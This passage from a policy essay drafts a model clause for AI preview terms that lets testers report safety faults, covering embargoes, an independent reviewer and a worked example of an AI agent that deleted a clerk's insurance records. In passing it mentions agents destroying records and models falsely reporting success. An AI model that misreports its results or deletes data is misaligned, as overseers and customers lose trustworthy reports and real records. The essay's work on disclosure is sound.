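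The method comes from software security, where a published flaw can help criminals until the maker fixes it. In a 2023 statement that Longpre and colleagues quote, the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, argued that the same norms should eventually apply when AI systems behave in unintended ways. Developers would have time to fix a problem before it was disclosed, and people who reported it in good faith would not face retaliation.

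It makes sense to embargo instructions for an attack for longer than the news that a fault exists. An embargo suits the exact wording of a jailbreak, which developers may be able to block within weeks. It is less suitable for news that a product has deleted records, which helps other customers far more than it helps attackers. A 90-day embargo could also last beyond the preview, delaying the warning until after the product had gone on sale.

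Some flaws also cannot be fully fixed. For example, a developer can make a model less likely to falsely report success, but may never eliminate the behaviour. If the embargo ended only when the developer announced a fix, the developer could prolong it indefinitely, so any embargo needs a fixed end date.

### A carve-out for preview terms

A developer could add the following clause to its preview terms. "We" and "us" mean the developer.

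> 1. These terms do not stop anyone who uses the preview from reporting a safety concern, meaning a reasonable belief that the preview has harmed or could harm people, property or data.
> 2. A user may report the concern to us or to a public authority at any time, and may include any of our confidential information that is relevant.
> 3. Fifteen days after telling us, a user may tell anyone else what they saw the preview do, and may show its output. They need not wait if people need the warning to avoid serious harm.
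> 4. Reports under paragraph 3 must leave out personal data and trade secrets, meaning details of how the preview works internally that would help a competitor copy it. They must also leave out instructions for defeating a safeguard until we have fixed the fault or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first.
> 5. We may ask the independent reviewer named in these terms to order a redaction or a longer delay. The reviewer must decide within ten working days, and only the disputed details must wait for the decision. The reviewer may not suppress a warning that a fault exists.
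> 6. We will not sue or suspend a user, or the organisation they work for, because of a report that follows these rules. This does not protect statements that the user knows to be false.

"Anyone who uses the preview" includes employees whose managers accepted the terms for them. "Reasonable belief" follows OpenAI's staff policy and means that a tester does not have to prove the danger or identify a law the developer has broken. "Could do so" covers hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. The clause includes data because many AI agent failures destroy records without injuring people.

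Paragraph 2 follows the rule for hospital record systems, which lets clinicians send confidential information about hazards to government agencies. "At any time" means a tester need not warn the developer before contacting an authority. Officials may receive trade secrets this way, and officials sometimes leak information. This is less risky than publication, and an investigator may need the secret to find the cause of an incident.

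The words "what they saw" in paragraph 3 let testers describe their own experience but not pass on what the developer told them in confidence. The right to show output overrides a ban like Google's, so other people can examine the evidence. The 15-day wait matches California's usual deadline for a developer to report a critical safety incident. It is close to the 12 business days that OpenAI reportedly set itself for publishing incidents that need a minor investigation. The exception for serious harm would apply if, for example, a preview was recommending lethal doses of a medicine to patients.

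The two-week waiting period also lets the developer correct many false reports before they are published, such as when a tester has misread a log or blamed the agent for following a badly worded instruction. If the tester isn't convinced, she may publish an honest mistake, and the developer can respond in public. A competitor that joined the preview to embarrass the developer could not publish a knowingly false report, but it could publish a true one, because other customers need to know about a real fault whatever the reporter's motive.

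Paragraph 4 uses a definition of trade secrets close to Saunders's. Without it, a developer might claim that everything an unreleased model does is a trade secret, which would make the exception worthless. The redactions protect private records and most of the knowledge a competitor could use. In a few cases the evidence is itself a trade secret, as when the training method causes a fault. The tester could then give the full evidence only to an authority.

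Under paragraph 5, a developer that objects has to persuade a reviewer. It could ask for a delay of more than 90 days if a model had produced instructions for making a dangerous virus, because repairing the model would not make those instructions safe to publish. The reviewer might be a university or a nonprofit, but its independence would depend on who appoints and pays it. A developer that chose a friendly reviewer could still delay the details, but not the warning.

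Paragraph 6 protects the tester's employer because a developer can pressure an employee by threatening the company's account. It works like a safe harbor but does not authorise probing. A tester who tried to defeat a safeguard could report what she found, but the developer could still suspend her for the test unless it had also adopted the promises Longpre and colleagues propose.

### The clerk's four reports

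The clerk at the insurance broker has her screenshots and the log with clients' names. Later, the developer tells her in a confidential reply that other testers have lost records too. Suppose the preview terms contain the model clause, the broker agrees to her reports, and she writes to the developer on 1 June.

| Recipient | Earliest date | What the clause lets her send |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 June | Screenshots and log |
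| Regulator | 1 June | Screenshots, log and, once it arrives, the developer's reply |
| Incident database | 16 June | Her account, the screenshots and the log without clients' names |
| Journalist | 16 June | The same as for the database |

The clause changes little for developers, because testers can normally report faults to them anyway. Some developers already have a channel for this. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, for example, gives users an email address for reporting safety issues and jailbreaks. Data protection law still applies, so the clerk should remove the clients' names unless the developer needs them to trace the fault.

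The regulator benefits most, because the clause lets the clerk add the developer's reply to her own evidence. The regulator then learns that the fault has affected several firms and can ask the developer how many.

The journalist has to wait until 16 June because lost insurance records probably do not amount to the serious harm that would let the tester skip the delay. If the developer repairs the agent on 10 June, the tester may still publish, and the developer can say that the fault no longer exists. The tester may not show the journalist the developer's reply. The journalist can ask the developer whether other testers lost records, but the clause only permits people to speak and does not oblige the developer to answer. Other testers could therefore go on losing records during the 15 days unless the developer or the regulator warns them.

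The AI Incident Database normally requires a public source, so permission to submit a report may not be enough. The clerk could publish her own account first, but she would do better to wait for the journalist's article because the database's editors prefer independent reporting. The editors usually exclude errors confined to testing, but that exclusion should not apply here because the broker lost real records.

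Suppose the developer objects on 10 June because her screenshot shows the name of a feature it has not announced. While she waits for the reviewer's decision, due by 24 June, she can describe the deletion and publish the screenshot with the name covered. But if the whole agent is secret, any warning useful to other firms has to reveal that it exists, and the developer would lose some commercial surprise.

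The clause cannot release the clerk from her employment contract. Only the broker, or a law that overrides the contract, can release her. Paragraph 6 should make the broker less afraid of losing access to the agent, but the broker may still refuse consent to protect its reputation.

### Whether companies would invite fewer testers

A developer that cannot control what testers say may invite fewer of them. The measures in the clause cannot fully prevent this, because no contract can make a company hold a preview or invite a particular person. The developer could leave the clerk's firm out of its next preview without giving a reason. It could also choose people who already admire the product, as Tesla did with the first drivers of its Full Self-Driving software.

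Past cases do not suggest that companies would stop testing with outsiders altogether. Tesla gave its software to more drivers in the same month it dropped its confidentiality agreement, and Google has exempted a growing list of preview models from its ban on disclosing output. But both companies made these changes voluntarily, probably for commercial reasons, and a developer required to accept an exception might behave differently.

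Companies can also restrict information internally. Until July 2026, Anthropic required its unredacted risk reports to go to all staff with regular clearance. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, while the rest receive versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited sensitive content and the company's growth, and did not mention whistleblowing. But the policy relies on employees who read the full reports to object if the public version hides something important, and fewer employees may now be able to do that.

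One partial remedy is to let an outside body choose some of the testers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, public bodies or nonprofits could decide which researchers get access to released models. Meta shared social media data with researchers in a similar way, through the University of Michigan. If such a body filled a fifth of the places in a preview, a developer could not easily exclude everyone who had criticised it. Longpre and colleagues admit that companies could choose only a few partners and leave out the more critical ones. A developer that disliked the arrangement could also test only with its own staff, so nobody outside would see the faults until the product went on sale.
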